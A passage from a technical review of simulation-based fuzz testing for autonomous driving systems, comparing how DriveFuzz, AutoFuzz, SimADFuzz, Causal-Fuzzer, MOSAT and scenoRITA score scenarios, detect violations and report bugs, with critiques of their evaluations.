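| Oversteer (frames) | 0 | 5 |
| Understeer (frames) | 0 | 3 |
| Minimum distance | 0.5 m | 20 m |
| Score with *c* = 1 | −5 | −14.05 |
| Score with *c* = 10 | −23 | −14.5 |

The fuzzer keeps the puddle and discards the pedestrian at a weight of 1, and does the reverse at a weight of 10. Kim and colleagues weighted all the terms equally in their experiments to avoid favouring one kind of violation.

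Equal weights still favour the first five terms, because those terms count frames. At 20 frames per second, the rate at which Yang and colleagues ran CARLA, an emergency stop from 50 km/h at 0.6 g takes 2.4 seconds and adds 47 points. With *c* = 1, a near miss would have to come within about 2 cm to add as much. An ADS that brakes hard and correctly for a pedestrian therefore scores badly. That's acceptable in a search signal, since a scene that forces an emergency stop is worth mutating further, but it makes the score unsuitable as a grade for the ADS.

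Yang and colleagues apparently count events instead of frames. In their T-junction scene, the ego vehicle has to brake hard twice and never comes closer than 5 m. They count two hard brakings, which makes the score −2.2. Distance matters much more to the score when events are counted. The score does at least reflect the second stop, which minimum distance alone does not. They object that a bare count leaves out when and where the braking happened.

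One of the Behavior Agent bugs shows best what the driving-quality score adds. When the wheels spin on a puddle, the controller keeps increasing the torque to reach its target speed, so the car shoots forward out of control when it leaves the puddle and its tyres grip again. DriveFuzz found the bug by moving puddles to wherever they caused the most oversteer and hard acceleration. A fuzzer that scores only the distance to other cars would have had no guidance toward this bug, because no other car is involved.

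The driving-quality score misses misbehaviour when the car drives smoothly. Kim and colleagues give the example of a car that smoothly follows a fake lane marking onto the pavement. The same must be true of a car that runs a red light at a steady speed on an empty road. The oracles can flag that offence when it happens, but the score does not guide the search towards it.

### What counts as a violation

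DriveFuzz checks every frame against three oracles. The collision oracle flags contact with any object, person or vehicle. The infraction oracle flags speeding, lane invasion and running a red light. The immobility oracle flags a car that has stood still for 60 seconds without a good reason such as a red light, since other vehicles could hit a car stranded in a junction. The simulation ends at the first violation.

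Unlike AV-Fuzzer's oracle, none of these depends on who was at fault. Kim and colleagues rely on the validity limits to exclude scenes in which the ego vehicle could not have avoided a violation. They concede that some offences are harmless in context, such as crossing a solid line to get round a parked car, and they let the tester adjust the rules.

To check its oracles, DriveFuzz deliberately caused driving violations in five ways, for example by disabling traffic-light detection or steering the car to the left, and ran 100 scenarios of each. The oracles caught 496 of the 500 violations and raised no false alarms. They missed four lane invasions because of a known problem with CARLA's sensor.

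Violations in ordinary runs can be harder to label than these blatant ones. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) ran DriveFuzz on Autoware 1,000 times and got 169 runs with at least one violation. A manual review of those 169 found that 13 had the wrong combination of labels and another 19 were uncertain. Red-light labels were the most common, appearing on 150 runs, followed by lane invasions on 76, collisions on 23 and stuck cars on 10. Many runs had more than one label.

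A single fault could account for most of those 150 red-light labels. Kim and colleagues' bug list includes one in which Autoware detects traffic lights but fails to tag them as such, so it cannot act on them. A fuzzer that leaves each seed at the first violation is poorly suited to an ADS with such a fault, because the common violation ends the search before it reaches a rarer one.

Failures that share a label may not share a cause, either. Cao and colleagues had language models write new versions of 30 of the failures, changing the weather or traffic but intending each version to fail for the same reason as the original. Of the 180 versions, 94 triggered an oracle, but the reviewers could confirm the original cause in only 65.

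### Thirty-four bugs in a week

Kim and colleagues report their main result as a number of bugs, which is more informative than a number of violations. They replayed the recorded data of each failure and checked in turn whether the sensors had read the scene correctly, perception had interpreted it correctly, planning had found a workable path, and control had issued the right commands. They counted failures with the same root cause as one bug.

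About a week of fuzzing produced 34 bugs, of which 33 were new: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA itself, which means that some apparent driving faults were really the simulator's. The remaining one was a known Autoware issue. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed ten, eight in Autoware and two in CARLA. The 30 new bugs in the two driving systems were in these parts:

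| | Autoware | Behavior Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 2 |

Of the 30 bugs DriveFuzz found, 22 are logic errors. Behavior Agent looks for obstacles only in its own lane, so it drives into a roundabout without checking for cars already there. Autoware loses track of its position under bridges, probably because its matching method ignores altitude. At the bottom of a steep hill, its lidar picks up the flat road ahead as a huge obstacle, and the car stops permanently.

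Another Autoware bug shows why it helps to test the whole system. Perception measures the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and planning doesn't allow for the car's size either. This does no visible harm on a straight road, but in a turn the corner of the bumper can hit an object that partly blocks the junction. In the team's trials, the crash happened only when the object stood between 14.6 and 15.26 m from the car's starting point. A fuzzer has to place an object within that 66 cm range to find the bug, which is a good reason to mutate positions repeatedly instead of trying a few by hand.

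Six of the bugs are missing features, and four of those are debatable. Neither ADS does anything to avoid a car that approaches from the side or from behind, and Kim and colleagues count this as two bugs in each. They reason that the lidar covers all directions, so the software has detected the other car and could accelerate or steer away. A tester who counts only crashes that the ego vehicle caused would probably exclude these four.

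The wider set of oracles mattered because a collision oracle alone would have missed eight of the 33 new bugs, including the one in which a hill stops Autoware permanently. The other 25 had collisions among their symptoms.

### What the feedback is worth

A run took 150 seconds on average, and simulation accounted for 94% of that. Mutating the scene, checking the oracles, computing the score and logging took the other nine seconds or so. Speeding up those steps would therefore gain almost nothing, and finding more bugs in a week would require more hardware or better-chosen runs. The team ran four simulations in parallel on a server with eight graphics cards. If all four ran continuously, they would complete about 16,000 runs in a week, which works out to one bug for every 470 runs.

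DriveFuzz tests whether the score helps with choosing runs by fuzzing Autoware for six hours with it and six hours without it, three times each and always from the same seed. It found 19 violations on average with the score and 10 without it.

That is a large difference for such a small experiment, but all 19 violations came from three bugs, and the starting seed had already revealed one of them. Two of the three are the side and rear collisions that Autoware makes no attempt to avoid. So the experiment shows that the score leads to more ways of triggering bugs that are already within reach. Kim and colleagues conclude that it also improves the chance of finding bugs, which seems likely, but testing that would require counting the distinct bugs found from several different seeds.

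### The comparison with AV-Fuzzer

Kim and colleagues argue that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of their 34 bugs. They based this on reading its source code, without running it, and comparing what it could generate and detect with what each bug requires. DriveFuzz had reproduced all five of AV-Fuzzer's crash types, and eight of its bugs caused those crashes. Finding the other 26 requires something that AV-Fuzzer lacks: a pedestrian, a puddle, a different route, an oracle for traffic offences, or a fitness function that responds to anything besides distance.

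This is convincing evidence that DriveFuzz can reach faults that AV-Fuzzer can't. For example, AV-Fuzzer can't place a puddle, however long it runs. But the comparison doesn't measure efficiency, and nobody counted the faults that AV-Fuzzer's fast traffic could expose and DriveFuzz's slow traffic could not. Giving AV-Fuzzer more roads and more oracles would also close some of the gap without changing its search.

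Yang and colleagues ran each fuzzer for six hours on InterFuser, an end-to-end ADS, using the same seeds for all of them. DriveFuzz found 8 unique violations and AV-Fuzzer found 3. This ranking of the two older tools fits Kim and colleagues' argument, but a difference of five violations is small. Yang and colleagues also print DriveFuzz's formula with the wrong sign on the distance term. If their copy of DriveFuzz ran that way, a near miss would have improved a scene's score, and the search would have steered away from the scenes it was meant to find.

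### Stuck near one kind of failure

Kim and colleagues admit that the feedback can trap the search in a local optimum, a scene where no small change makes the driving worse, although it would be much worse in other scenes. DriveFuzz then misses bugs that have little to do with the score. Because it keeps only one scene per cycle, it can escape only by abandoning the seed.

Later work suggests that DriveFuzz misses many failures. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran two passes of DriveFuzz on routes that InterFuser and another end-to-end system, TransFuser, could normally complete. DriveFuzz found 33 failures in InterFuser and 37 in TransFuser. After each pass, the researchers ran their own tool, Foresee, on the routes where DriveFuzz had found none. Foresee searches a safe run for moments when an NPC's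 path crossed or nearly crossed the ego vehicle's, rebuilds about ten seconds around each one, and changes the nearest NPC's model or steering. It found another 31 failures in InterFuser and 17 in TransFuser.

DriveFuzz gives one score to a whole run and makes its changes before the run starts, so it can easily lose a near miss halfway along the route. Adding a car at the start changes everything that follows, and the two vehicles in the near miss may never meet again. Foresee keeps the near miss and varies only that moment. Its count of extra failures may be somewhat too high, however. Naziri and colleagues describe Foresee's steering changes as slight, but the tool draws the angle at random from the simulator's full range, from hard left to hard right, and a crash with a neighbouring car that swerves at full lock is not always avoidable.

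ScenarioFuzz, presented by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Dance of the ADS*, uses nearly the same loop as DriveFuzz but limits how long the search can stay with one seed. The more often a seed has been used, the less likely it is to return to the queue, and a seed that stops producing failures is replaced. Wang and colleagues also object to DriveFuzz's random placement, because two random points on a city map can be very far apart, which makes runs long and resource-intensive, and NPCs that start anywhere within a set distance of the ego vehicle may follow paths that no real driver would take. ScenarioFuzz takes its starting points and paths from the map's road network. It also produces many mutants per cycle and simulates only those that a neural network, trained on earlier runs, rates as most likely to fail. On average, it found 103% more failing scenarios per unit of time than the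 fuzzers it was compared with, and it uncovered 58 bugs in six ADSs.

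## AutoFuzz, learning from earlier runs which scenarios to try

AutoFuzz used a neural network to choose scenarios three years before ScenarioFuzz did. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray of Columbia University describe it in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021, revised 2022). Whereas DriveFuzz uses a run's score once, to choose the next scene, AutoFuzz trains its network on the results of every run, so even an uneventful drive helps by marking a region of scenarios that is probably safe.

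AutoFuzz searches less widely than DriveFuzz in one respect. The tester first picks a traffic situation, such as a right turn behind a slowing car, and AutoFuzz varies the details within it.

### A grammar for scenarios

Zhong and colleagues took their situations from the US traffic safety agency's list of common events leading to crashes. In the right-turn situation, a car ahead of the ego vehicle slows or stops near a junction while a pedestrian crosses. They made this searchable by describing it with 26 fields, each with a range of values.

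The fields come from a grammar, a formal description of what a valid scenario may contain. The team derived it from CARLA's programming interface. The call that creates a pedestrian, for instance, needs a pedestrian model and a starting point with a direction, so the grammar has fields for these. Some of the right-turn fields are:

| Part of the scene | Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Background | weather and lighting | 15 presets |
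| Background | road friction | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Pedestrian | trigger distance | 10 to 50 m |
| Pedestrian | walking speed | 0 to 4 m/s |
| Car ahead | type, colour | 11 types, 5 colours |
| Car ahead | initial speed | 2 to 5 m/s |
| Car ahead | speed after its trigger | 0 to 2 m/s |

In AutoFuzz, an NPC's trigger distance controls when it acts. A pedestrian stands still until the ego vehicle is closer than that distance and then walks, whereas DriveFuzz's pedestrians cannot wait like this. Each AutoFuzz NPC changes its behaviour only once in a run, because giving it a separate position for every moment would make the search space unmanageable.

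Three of the 26 fields give the numbers of pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. This situation always has one pedestrian, one vehicle and no fixed objects, so only the other 23 fields can vary.

Ranges alone don't keep a scenario sensible, so the tester can also add constraints, which are linear inequalities between fields. To make car A travel at no more than half the speed of car B, the tester writes

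speed<sub>A</sub> − 0.5 × speed<sub>B</sub> ≤ 0

If a random draw breaks a constraint, AutoFuzz draws again, and it reports an error if it has no valid scenario after a set number of attempts. Checking constraints before simulation avoids runs that would only load and reject an impossible scene.

### The objectives

AutoFuzz looks for two types of violation, and has three measures for each.

For collisions, AutoFuzz uses the ego vehicle's speed at impact (set to −1 if there is no impact), the minimum distance to other objects, and the minimum angle between an object and the camera's direction. The angle steers the search towards crashes with objects the camera could see.

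To find scenarios where the car leaves the road, AutoFuzz uses the car's minimum distance to a lane with opposing traffic, its minimum distance to ground where cars can't drive, and its maximum deviation from the route. Deviation is the distance from the lane centre multiplied by the angle between the car and the lane. A car that is parallel to its lane but a metre off centre has a deviation of zero, so only the other two measures reflect its position.

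The fitness is a weighted sum, which the search minimises:

*F*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>3</sub>*F*<sub>3</sub>(*x*)

Here *x* is a scenario that satisfies all the constraints, and the tester sets the weights. Impact speed and deviation need negative weights because the search should make them large. Some other fuzzers keep such goals separate. Zhong and colleagues combine them because they want to find as many violations as possible, including minor ones, and don't need the best trade-offs between goals.

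AutoFuzz's oracle is stricter than a plain collision check. It counts a crash only if the ego vehicle did not stop. For driving systems that rely on a front camera, the crash must also have happened within the camera's view. Apollo has all-round lidar, so this condition does not apply. The team inspected a sample of the crashes by hand and judged that correct driving could have avoided them.

### When two violations count as different

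Zhong and colleagues define a unique violation by comparing scenarios field by field, using two thresholds. Two violations of the same type are unique if at least *th*<sub>1</sub> percent of the changeable fields differ. A discrete field, such as a colour, differs if its two values are not identical. A continuous field, such as a speed, differs if the gap between its two values is at least *th*<sub>2</sub> percent of the field's range.

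Take two invented collisions, X and Y, from the right-turn situation. Six fields have different values and the other 17 are identical.

| Field | X | Y | Gap as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear noon | rainy sunset | discrete |
| Type of car ahead | saloon | van | discrete |
| Colour of car ahead | black | white | discrete |
| Initial speed of car ahead | 3.0 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 20% |
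| Pedestrian's trigger distance | 20 m | 26 m | 15% |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 5% |

The default thresholds in the paper's text are *th*<sub>1</sub> = 10% and *th*<sub>2</sub> = 50%. With these values, X and Y would need to differ in at least three of the 23 fields for Y to count as a new violation. They differ in weather, type and colour, so Y would count, largely because a car has a different colour. If the two values were swapped, X and Y would have to differ in 12 fields, with each continuous field differing by at least 10% of its range. Only five fields differ enough, so Y would be a duplicate.

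The swapped version is almost certainly the one they used. They tested nine combinations of thresholds on a situation with 47 fields, running 300 simulations each after the seed stage, and labelled the results the other way round from the text. AutoFuzz's counts are below, with the best rival's in brackets:

| Share of fields that must differ | Gap of 5% | Gap of 10% | Gap of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
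| 25% | 175 (138) | 168 (142) | 161 (131) |
| 50% | 173 (146) | 169 (131) | 35 (31) |
| 75% | 26 (16) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The zeros make sense only with these labels. Two values drawn at random from a range differ by at least a tenth of it 81% of the time, so two random scenarios differ in about four fifths of their continuous fields. With these labels, few scenarios can differ in three quarters of their fields from every violation found so far. With the labels reversed, a scenario would need to differ in only five of its 47 fields, which could be the weather, types and colours.

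AutoFuzz leads in all seven settings where any tool finds something, so its lead does not depend on one choice of thresholds. The thresholds do affect how much it finds, since doubling the required gap from 10% to 20% cuts its total from 169 to 35 with the same driver and number of runs.

Neither threshold is based on the cause of a crash, so crashes with different causes count as one if their scenarios are similar. Zhong and colleagues would prefer a definition based on the internal fault, such as a failure to detect a pedestrian for two seconds, but AutoFuzz has no access to the ADS's internal state. Cao and colleagues use recorded traces of each failure, and treat two failures as the same only if the oracle results are compatible and the traces are consistent with the same root cause.

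### One generation

AutoFuzz first needs examples to learn from. By default, it spends its first 500 runs, ten generations of 50, on a genetic algorithm without the network. After that, a generation has these steps:

1. **Choose parents.** AutoFuzz makes two copies of each scenario in the population and pairs the copies at random. The scenario with the better fitness in each pair becomes a parent. This is a binary tournament.
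2. **Cross them.** For each field, the children usually get values close to those of their parents. Trigger distances of 20 and 30 m might become 21 and 29 m.
3. **Mutate.** Each field changes with a probability of five divided by the number of fields, so a child has about five mutated fields, however large the scenario is.
4. **Drop near-duplicates.** AutoFuzz removes any candidate that is too similar, by the uniqueness rule, to a known violation or to another candidate. It breeds more candidates than it can run, and fills any gap with random ones.
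5. **Rank.** The network estimates how likely each remaining candidate is to cause a violation, and AutoFuzz keeps the top 50.
6. **Shift.** AutoFuzz adjusts the less promising of these 50 to raise the network's estimate.
7. **Simulate.** All 50 run. The best scenarios from the old population and the new one survive.

In a tournament, the best scenario can win at most two of every 50 parent places, however much better it scores than the others. This makes it harder for one scenario's descendants to take over the population, as they did in AV-Fuzzer, but cannot prevent it over many generations.

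The network is tiny by current standards, with a single hidden layer of 150 units. It takes the list of field values as input and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the scenario leads to a violation. AutoFuzz retrains it in every generation on all the runs so far. Producing a generation takes about 10 seconds, while 50 simulations at 40 seconds each take 2,000 seconds, so the network saves time overall if it avoids a single run. Unlike a surrogate model, it doesn't replace the simulator, because AutoFuzz simulates every scenario it reports.

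Step 6 uses a method from attacks on image classifiers. The network is a smooth formula, so AutoFuzz can compute its gradient, which is how much a slight increase in each field would change the network's confidence. AutoFuzz moves all the fields a small step in the direction that raises the confidence, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, up to 255 times. It stops early if the confidence passes 0.9 or the next step would bring the scenario too close to a known violation.

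A step can break a constraint, so AutoFuzz checks each step and moves back any that fail. Suppose car A travels at 3 m/s and car B at 8 m/s, and A must not exceed half of B's speed. The gradient step adds 0.6 to A's speed and subtracts 0.4 from B's. AutoFuzz applies the constraint to the step alone, which gives 0.6 − 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.8. This is above zero, so the step fails. The nearest step that passes is −0.04 for A and −0.08 for B, which barely changes the speeds.

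Yet the original step was legal, since 3.6 is less than half of 7.6. For a constraint like this one, whose right-hand side is zero, checking the step alone guarantees a valid result, but it also rejects useful steps when the scenario is well within the constraint. The guarantee fails if the right-hand side is positive. Suppose car A may go up to 2 m/s faster than car B and is already going 2 m/s faster. A step that adds another 2 m/s to the difference would pass the check but break the constraint.

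Some violations are also hard to approach step by step. In one right-turn scene, a pedestrian is hidden behind the car ahead. When that car travels at 2 m/s, the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian late but is going slowly enough to stop. At 3 m/s, it sees them too late and hits them. At 4 m/s, it sees them earlier and brakes in time. The crash occurs in a narrow band of speeds between two safe values, and a network trained without examples from inside that band is unlikely to predict it.

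### How much the learning helped

Zhong and colleagues tested four driving systems:

- LBC, an end-to-end driver that works from camera images, in CARLA
- two rule-based drivers in CARLA, which receive the true positions of everything around them
- Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL

In a first experiment on the right-turn situation, with 700 runs for each driver, AutoFuzz found 575 unique violations by LBC and 80 and 70 by the two rule-based drivers. LBC failed in about four runs out of five. It is easy to find a violation by a driver this weak, but harder to find different ones.

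The main comparison used LBC in four situations and tested AutoFuzz against two earlier genetic algorithms that also use machine learning, an improved version of one of them, and AV-Fuzzer. Each tool had 1,200 runs, about 13 hours of simulation. The first 500 were seed runs, except for AV-Fuzzer, which had no seed stage. The team repeated the comparison six times. All the tools used AutoFuzz's objectives, so AV-Fuzzer's search procedure was tested without its safety potential.

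AutoFuzz found 10 to 39% more unique violations than the best competing method. The reported p-value of 0.00395 is what the test gives when all six AutoFuzz repetitions beat every repetition of the competing method, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Removing either the gradient step or the ranking lowered the number of violations found, which suggests that both contribute.

AutoFuzz has an advantage in this comparison because it filters candidates with the same rule the team uses for scoring. Between 97 and 100% of its violations were unique, compared with 10 to 24% of AV-Fuzzer's. The fairest baseline is therefore the improved genetic algorithm, which has the same filter and also retrains its networks during the search. AutoFuzz beat it too. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to what the networks learn. The genetic algorithm's networks predict the value of each objective,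 while AutoFuzz's predicts only whether a violation will occur, which is what matters for the count.

AV-Fuzzer found fewer unique violations in its 1,200 runs than the other tools found in their seed stage. Zhong and colleagues blame a lack of variety. AV-Fuzzer's mutation rate is low, and its local fuzzer starts from copies of the best scenario so far, which stay the same until a better one turns up. When AV-Fuzzer restarts, it picks the candidates farthest from all earlier scenarios but doesn't compare them with each other, so the new population can be tightly clustered. This fits the clusters of identical collisions that Chen and colleagues later found in AV-Fuzzer's output. The lack of variety is also partly a result of the setting, since AV-Fuzzer's population of four was meant for two cars on a fixed road.

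The Apollo test was smaller, with 240 runs per tool and 11 fields. The ego vehicle turned left at a junction with traffic lights while another vehicle approached and a pedestrian crossed. AutoFuzz averaged 76 unique collisions, compared with 51 for the improved rival and 16 for AV-Fuzzer. Apollo's traffic-light detection did not work in this simulator, so the team gave Apollo the true state of the lights.

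They traced two of the collisions to different faults. In one, Apollo detected the pedestrian too late to stop. In the other, it tracked an oncoming truck reliably but planned its own speed badly.

### Repairing the driver

To see whether the violations could help improve the software, Zhong and colleagues took 200 collisions by LBC in each of the four situations and set half of them aside. One of the rule-based drivers then drove the scenarios from the other half as a teacher. The team trained LBC briefly on the camera images from the runs that the teacher completed, then tested it on the scenarios they had set aside.

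| Situation | Scenarios the teacher completed (of 100) | Held-out failures fixed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn behind a slowing car | 64 | 82 |
| Left turn without traffic lights | 47 | 76 |
| Crossing without traffic lights | 91 | 100 |
| Lane change | 64 | 75 |

Training for one pass over about 2,000 images fixed at least three quarters of the failures, which is a large effect for so little training. But the student fixed a larger share than the teacher could complete, even though the teacher had perfect knowledge of the traffic, possibly because LBC became more cautious in general. The team did not report a test of whether it still drove well on ordinary routes, and they call the study preliminary.

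### SimADFuzz and Causal-Fuzzer

Before a run, AutoFuzz's network uses only the scenario's settings. Two later tools learn from what happened during the run to decide what to change next.

SimADFuzz, from Yang and colleagues, estimates the probability of a violation from the position, speed, acceleration and heading of every vehicle over the whole run. The estimate comes from a trained Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. SimADFuzz selects parents using this probability, the minimum distance, the number of new violations, and a second model's score for how risky the shape of the road is.

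SimADFuzz also replaces any NPC car that moved less than 10 m in total or kept moving away from the ego vehicle, and gives the replacement a new random route. During crossover, if an NPC's path in one scenario crosses the ego vehicle's path in another, SimADFuzz swaps the NPC into the second scenario, where it is likely to affect the ego vehicle.

In three hours of fuzzing InterFuser, the full version of SimADFuzz found 24 unique violations, while a version with random selection and random mutation found 14. In a six-hour comparison, SimADFuzz found 35, but Yang and colleagues report DriveFuzz's total inconsistently. They give it as 18 in one place, but also say that SimADFuzz found 27 more than DriveFuzz, which implies a total of 8. In the 2025 version of the paper, they added LMDrive, an end-to-end ADS that uses a large language model, and ran each fuzzer for ten hours. SimADFuzz found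 73 more violations than TM-Fuzzer, a tool that adds and removes traffic during a run, 85 more than DriveFuzz and 150 more than AV-Fuzzer.

These margins look larger than they should for two reasons. First, the model needed 1,000 training scenarios of at most two minutes each, or up to 33 hours of simulated driving, which the fuzzing hours apparently don't include. Second, Yang and colleagues count violations as unique if they are more than 10 seconds or 30 metres apart, which favours tools that send the ego vehicle to new places. SimADFuzz changes the ego vehicle's route and covered 61% of the map, compared with 14% for DriveFuzz and 3% for AV-Fuzzer, which never changes the route. If an ADS cut across solid lines at every junction, SimADFuzz would record a new violation at each one.

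Causal-Fuzzer, the tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimates which NPC influenced the ego vehicle and mutates that one most often. It divides a circle of 50 m around the ego vehicle into 32 areas. At each moment, it records which areas contain a car, whether the ego vehicle is accelerating, braking, turning or holding steady, and whether a collision has happened. It then uses these records to fit weights for how strongly each item affects the others. An NPC's effect is the sum of the weights from the area it occupies to the other items, averaged over the run.

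In one example with two NPCs, a car in the opposite lane had an effect of 0.04 and a car in the next lane, going the same way, had an effect of 0.73. Causal-Fuzzer would then mutate them with probabilities of about 5% and 95%. In half of all mutations it ignores the effects and chooses at random, so it can still discover something unexpected. It also keeps scenarios that produce a pattern of links not seen in earlier runs.

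Calling the weights "causal" needs some caution. The fitting method assumes that every quantity is a weighted sum of its causes plus continuous random noise, but the records contain only zeros and ones from a single run. The weights are better understood as measuring which cars mattered, which is enough to guide mutation.

On Apollo 7.0, Causal-Fuzzer averaged 98.4 violations in ten hours, compared with 42.4 for the best rival, DoppelTest, a fuzzer that puts several copies of the ADS on the road together. Choosing NPCs at random reduced Causal-Fuzzer's average to 52.6, while switching off the feedback on new patterns reduced it only to 71.8, so most of the gain comes from choosing the right NPC to mutate.

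Causal-Fuzzer also reached its first failure sooner, after 32 runs on average compared with 71.5 for DoppelTest. Most of this lead comes from one of the four road situations, where Causal-Fuzzer needed 7.5 runs and DoppelTest needed 147. Without that situation, the averages are about 40 and 46. All of these figures are based on only two trials per situation.

### What practitioners made of AutoFuzz

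Song and colleagues presented AutoFuzz and 16 other research tools and methods to 21 practitioners at a carmaker. The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but could not use it yet. It works by changing a scenario's fields, but many of the practitioners' scenarios are recordings of real drives, which they can't fully search or modify. Their infrastructure also doesn't support large numbers of freely altered simulations.

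They were more positive about EpiTESTER, a genetic algorithm that uses a learned model to keep the less important fields of a scenario fixed and focus on the others. They called it highly useful because their collection of scenarios keeps growing and they need to know which ones matter. They also asked for a common framework for comparing such methods.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen describe a framework that gives five fuzzers the same starting scenarios and oracles. They left AutoFuzz out because its code depends too closely on the CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's official driving competition, to accept the shared scenarios or oracles. They also argue that AutoFuzz's five hand-designed situations limit the variety of its tests.

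AutoFuzz's code is still available in *ADFuzz*, an open-source package that also contains AV-Fuzzer and the other methods from the original comparison. The package's two main set-ups are LBC with CARLA 0.9.9 and Apollo with the 2021 version of LGSVL.

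## MOSAT, scenoRITA and BehAVExplor, ranking on several goals and keeping scenarios varied

AutoFuzz adds its measures into one score, then uses uniqueness thresholds to discard scenarios too similar to known violations. Three tools from 2022 and 2023 changed which scenarios the search keeps. MOSAT and scenoRITA rank scenarios on several goals without combining them into one score. BehAVExplor keeps a scenario if the ego vehicle did something new in it, even if the run was safe.

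### How a single score breeds copies

Suppose a population holds four scenarios with minimum distances of 0.5, 5, 6 and 7 m, and a typical mutation changes the distance by about a metre. Almost every child of the 0.5 m scenario ranks above every child of the others, so the next generation consists mostly of its children. The 7 m scenario might have led to a different crash after several more mutations, but the search discards it before then.

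Gentler selection, such as AutoFuzz's binary tournament, only delays the point at which one scenario's descendants take over the population. In a population of 50, if children were exact copies of their parents, copies of the best scenario would make up about half of it after five generations and more than 90% after seven. Mutation and crossover slow the takeover, but 1,000 runs are enough for 20 generations of that size.

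### Pareto ranking

One remedy is to make variety a goal alongside danger, so the fuzzer ranks scenarios on two scores. Here are four invented scenarios. Similarity to earlier scenarios runs from 0 (nothing like them) to 1 (a copy), and the search should minimize both scores.

| Scenario | Minimum distance | Similarity to earlier scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 0.9 |
| B | 3 m | 0.2 |
| C | 2 m | 0.5 |
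| D | 4 m | 0.6 |

A weighted sum, distance + *w* × similarity, requires the tester to choose *w*. A ranks first if *w* is below 2.5, C if it is between 2.5 and 3.33, and B if it is above 3.33. The choice is close to arbitrary because it is hard to say how many metres a unit of similarity is worth.

Pareto ranking needs no weight. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. C dominates D because it is less similar to earlier scenarios and also closer, and B dominates D too. A is more repetitive than D, so it does not dominate D. None of A, B and C dominates another, so they form the first front, and D falls into the second.

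The usual algorithm for this is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm. It pools parents and children, sorts the pool into fronts, and fills the next population one front at a time. When a front doesn't fit completely, it keeps the scenarios with the largest crowding distance. To compute a scenario's crowding distance, NSGA-II takes the gap between its two neighbours in the front on each goal, divides it by the front's range on that goal, and adds up the results. Scenarios at the ends of the front get an infinite value, so they are kept first.

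Let a scenario E, at 1.2 m and 0.8, join the front. Its neighbours are A and C:

(2 − 1)/(3 − 1) + (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.50 + 0.57 = 1.07

C is now between E and B, which gives it 0.90 + 0.86 = 1.76. If the fuzzer has room for three scenarios, it keeps A, B and C and drops E, even though E is the second most dangerous of the five. Ranking by distance alone would have kept A, E and C and dropped B, the scenario least like anything the fuzzer had run before.

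Crowding distance measures how far apart the scores are, so two very different traffic scenes with the same scores crowd each other out. Variety among scenes therefore depends mostly on the similarity goal, and NSGA-II produces much less varied scenes without such a goal.

### Ready-made sequences of manoeuvres

*MOSAT* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests Apollo with a multi-objective genetic algorithm that searches for scenarios that are both adversarial and diverse. It builds each scenario from atomic manoeuvres, which are single driving actions like the genes in AV-Fuzzer, and motif patterns, which are sequences of manoeuvres that challenge an ADS. According to *MARL-OT* (2025), a paper on a fuzzer that steers NPCs with reinforcement learning, the patterns come from real crashes.

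A pattern, or ready-made sequence of manoeuvres, helps the search find scenarios such as a car cutting in and then braking. A fuzzer that mutates one manoeuvre at a time has to find the cut-in first, keep it, and then find the braking. If the cut-in alone scores poorly, the search may drop it before adding the braking. A pattern inserts both at once, but it also biases the search towards problems that people have already seen.

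MOSAT also runs several searches in parallel and alternates their scenarios in one continuing simulation. Apollo keeps meeting different kinds of disturbance, as it would on a long journey. However, the state left over from one scenario can contribute to a failure in the next, which makes that failure harder to reproduce on its own.

MOSAT exposed 11 distinct types of violation in Apollo, six more than earlier tools found on the same road.

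### Making every part of an NPC mutable

In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) attributed the lack of variety to how scenarios are encoded. AV-Fuzzer's crossover moves whole cars between scenarios, so the same cars keep starting from the same places. scenoRITA evolves individual NPCs, each with nine fields: an identifier, start, destination, length, width, height, speed, type, and whether it moves. A scenario is a group of 10 to 30 NPCs plus a route for the ego vehicle.

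Crossover in scenoRITA swaps the fields between two random cut points in two NPCs from the same scenario. If a pedestrian gets a car's speed of 50 km/h, scenoRITA replaces it with a random value between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h. Mutation changes a field, or adds or removes an NPC. An NPC can end up with any start and destination, so the tool finds a legal path between them with the same kind of route-finding algorithm that an ADS uses. Nobody has to place cars by hand, so the tool can use every junction on a map.

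The five oracles follow the rules that Apollo's developers use to grade its driving:

| Violation | What the oracle flags | Score that guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | contact, unless the NPC was changing lanes or hit the ego vehicle from behind | smallest distance to the NPC |
| Speeding | more than 8 km/h over the limit | smallest margin below the limit |
| Unsafe lane change | more than 5 s on the line between two lanes | longest time on the line |
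| Fast acceleration | more than 4 m/s² | highest acceleration |
| Hard braking | more than 4 m/s² | strongest braking |

A run continues after a violation, unlike in DriveFuzz, so one scenario can reveal several kinds. Nothing after the first collision counts.

NSGA-II ranks the NPCs on the five scores, but four of the scores describe only the ego vehicle and are the same for every NPC in a scenario. Huai and colleagues describe selection and crossover as taking place within a scenario. If so, only distance separates the competing NPCs, and the ranking in effect uses one score instead of five. The variety of the scenarios probably comes more from the flexible encoding, the changing routes and the large number of runs than from the ranking.

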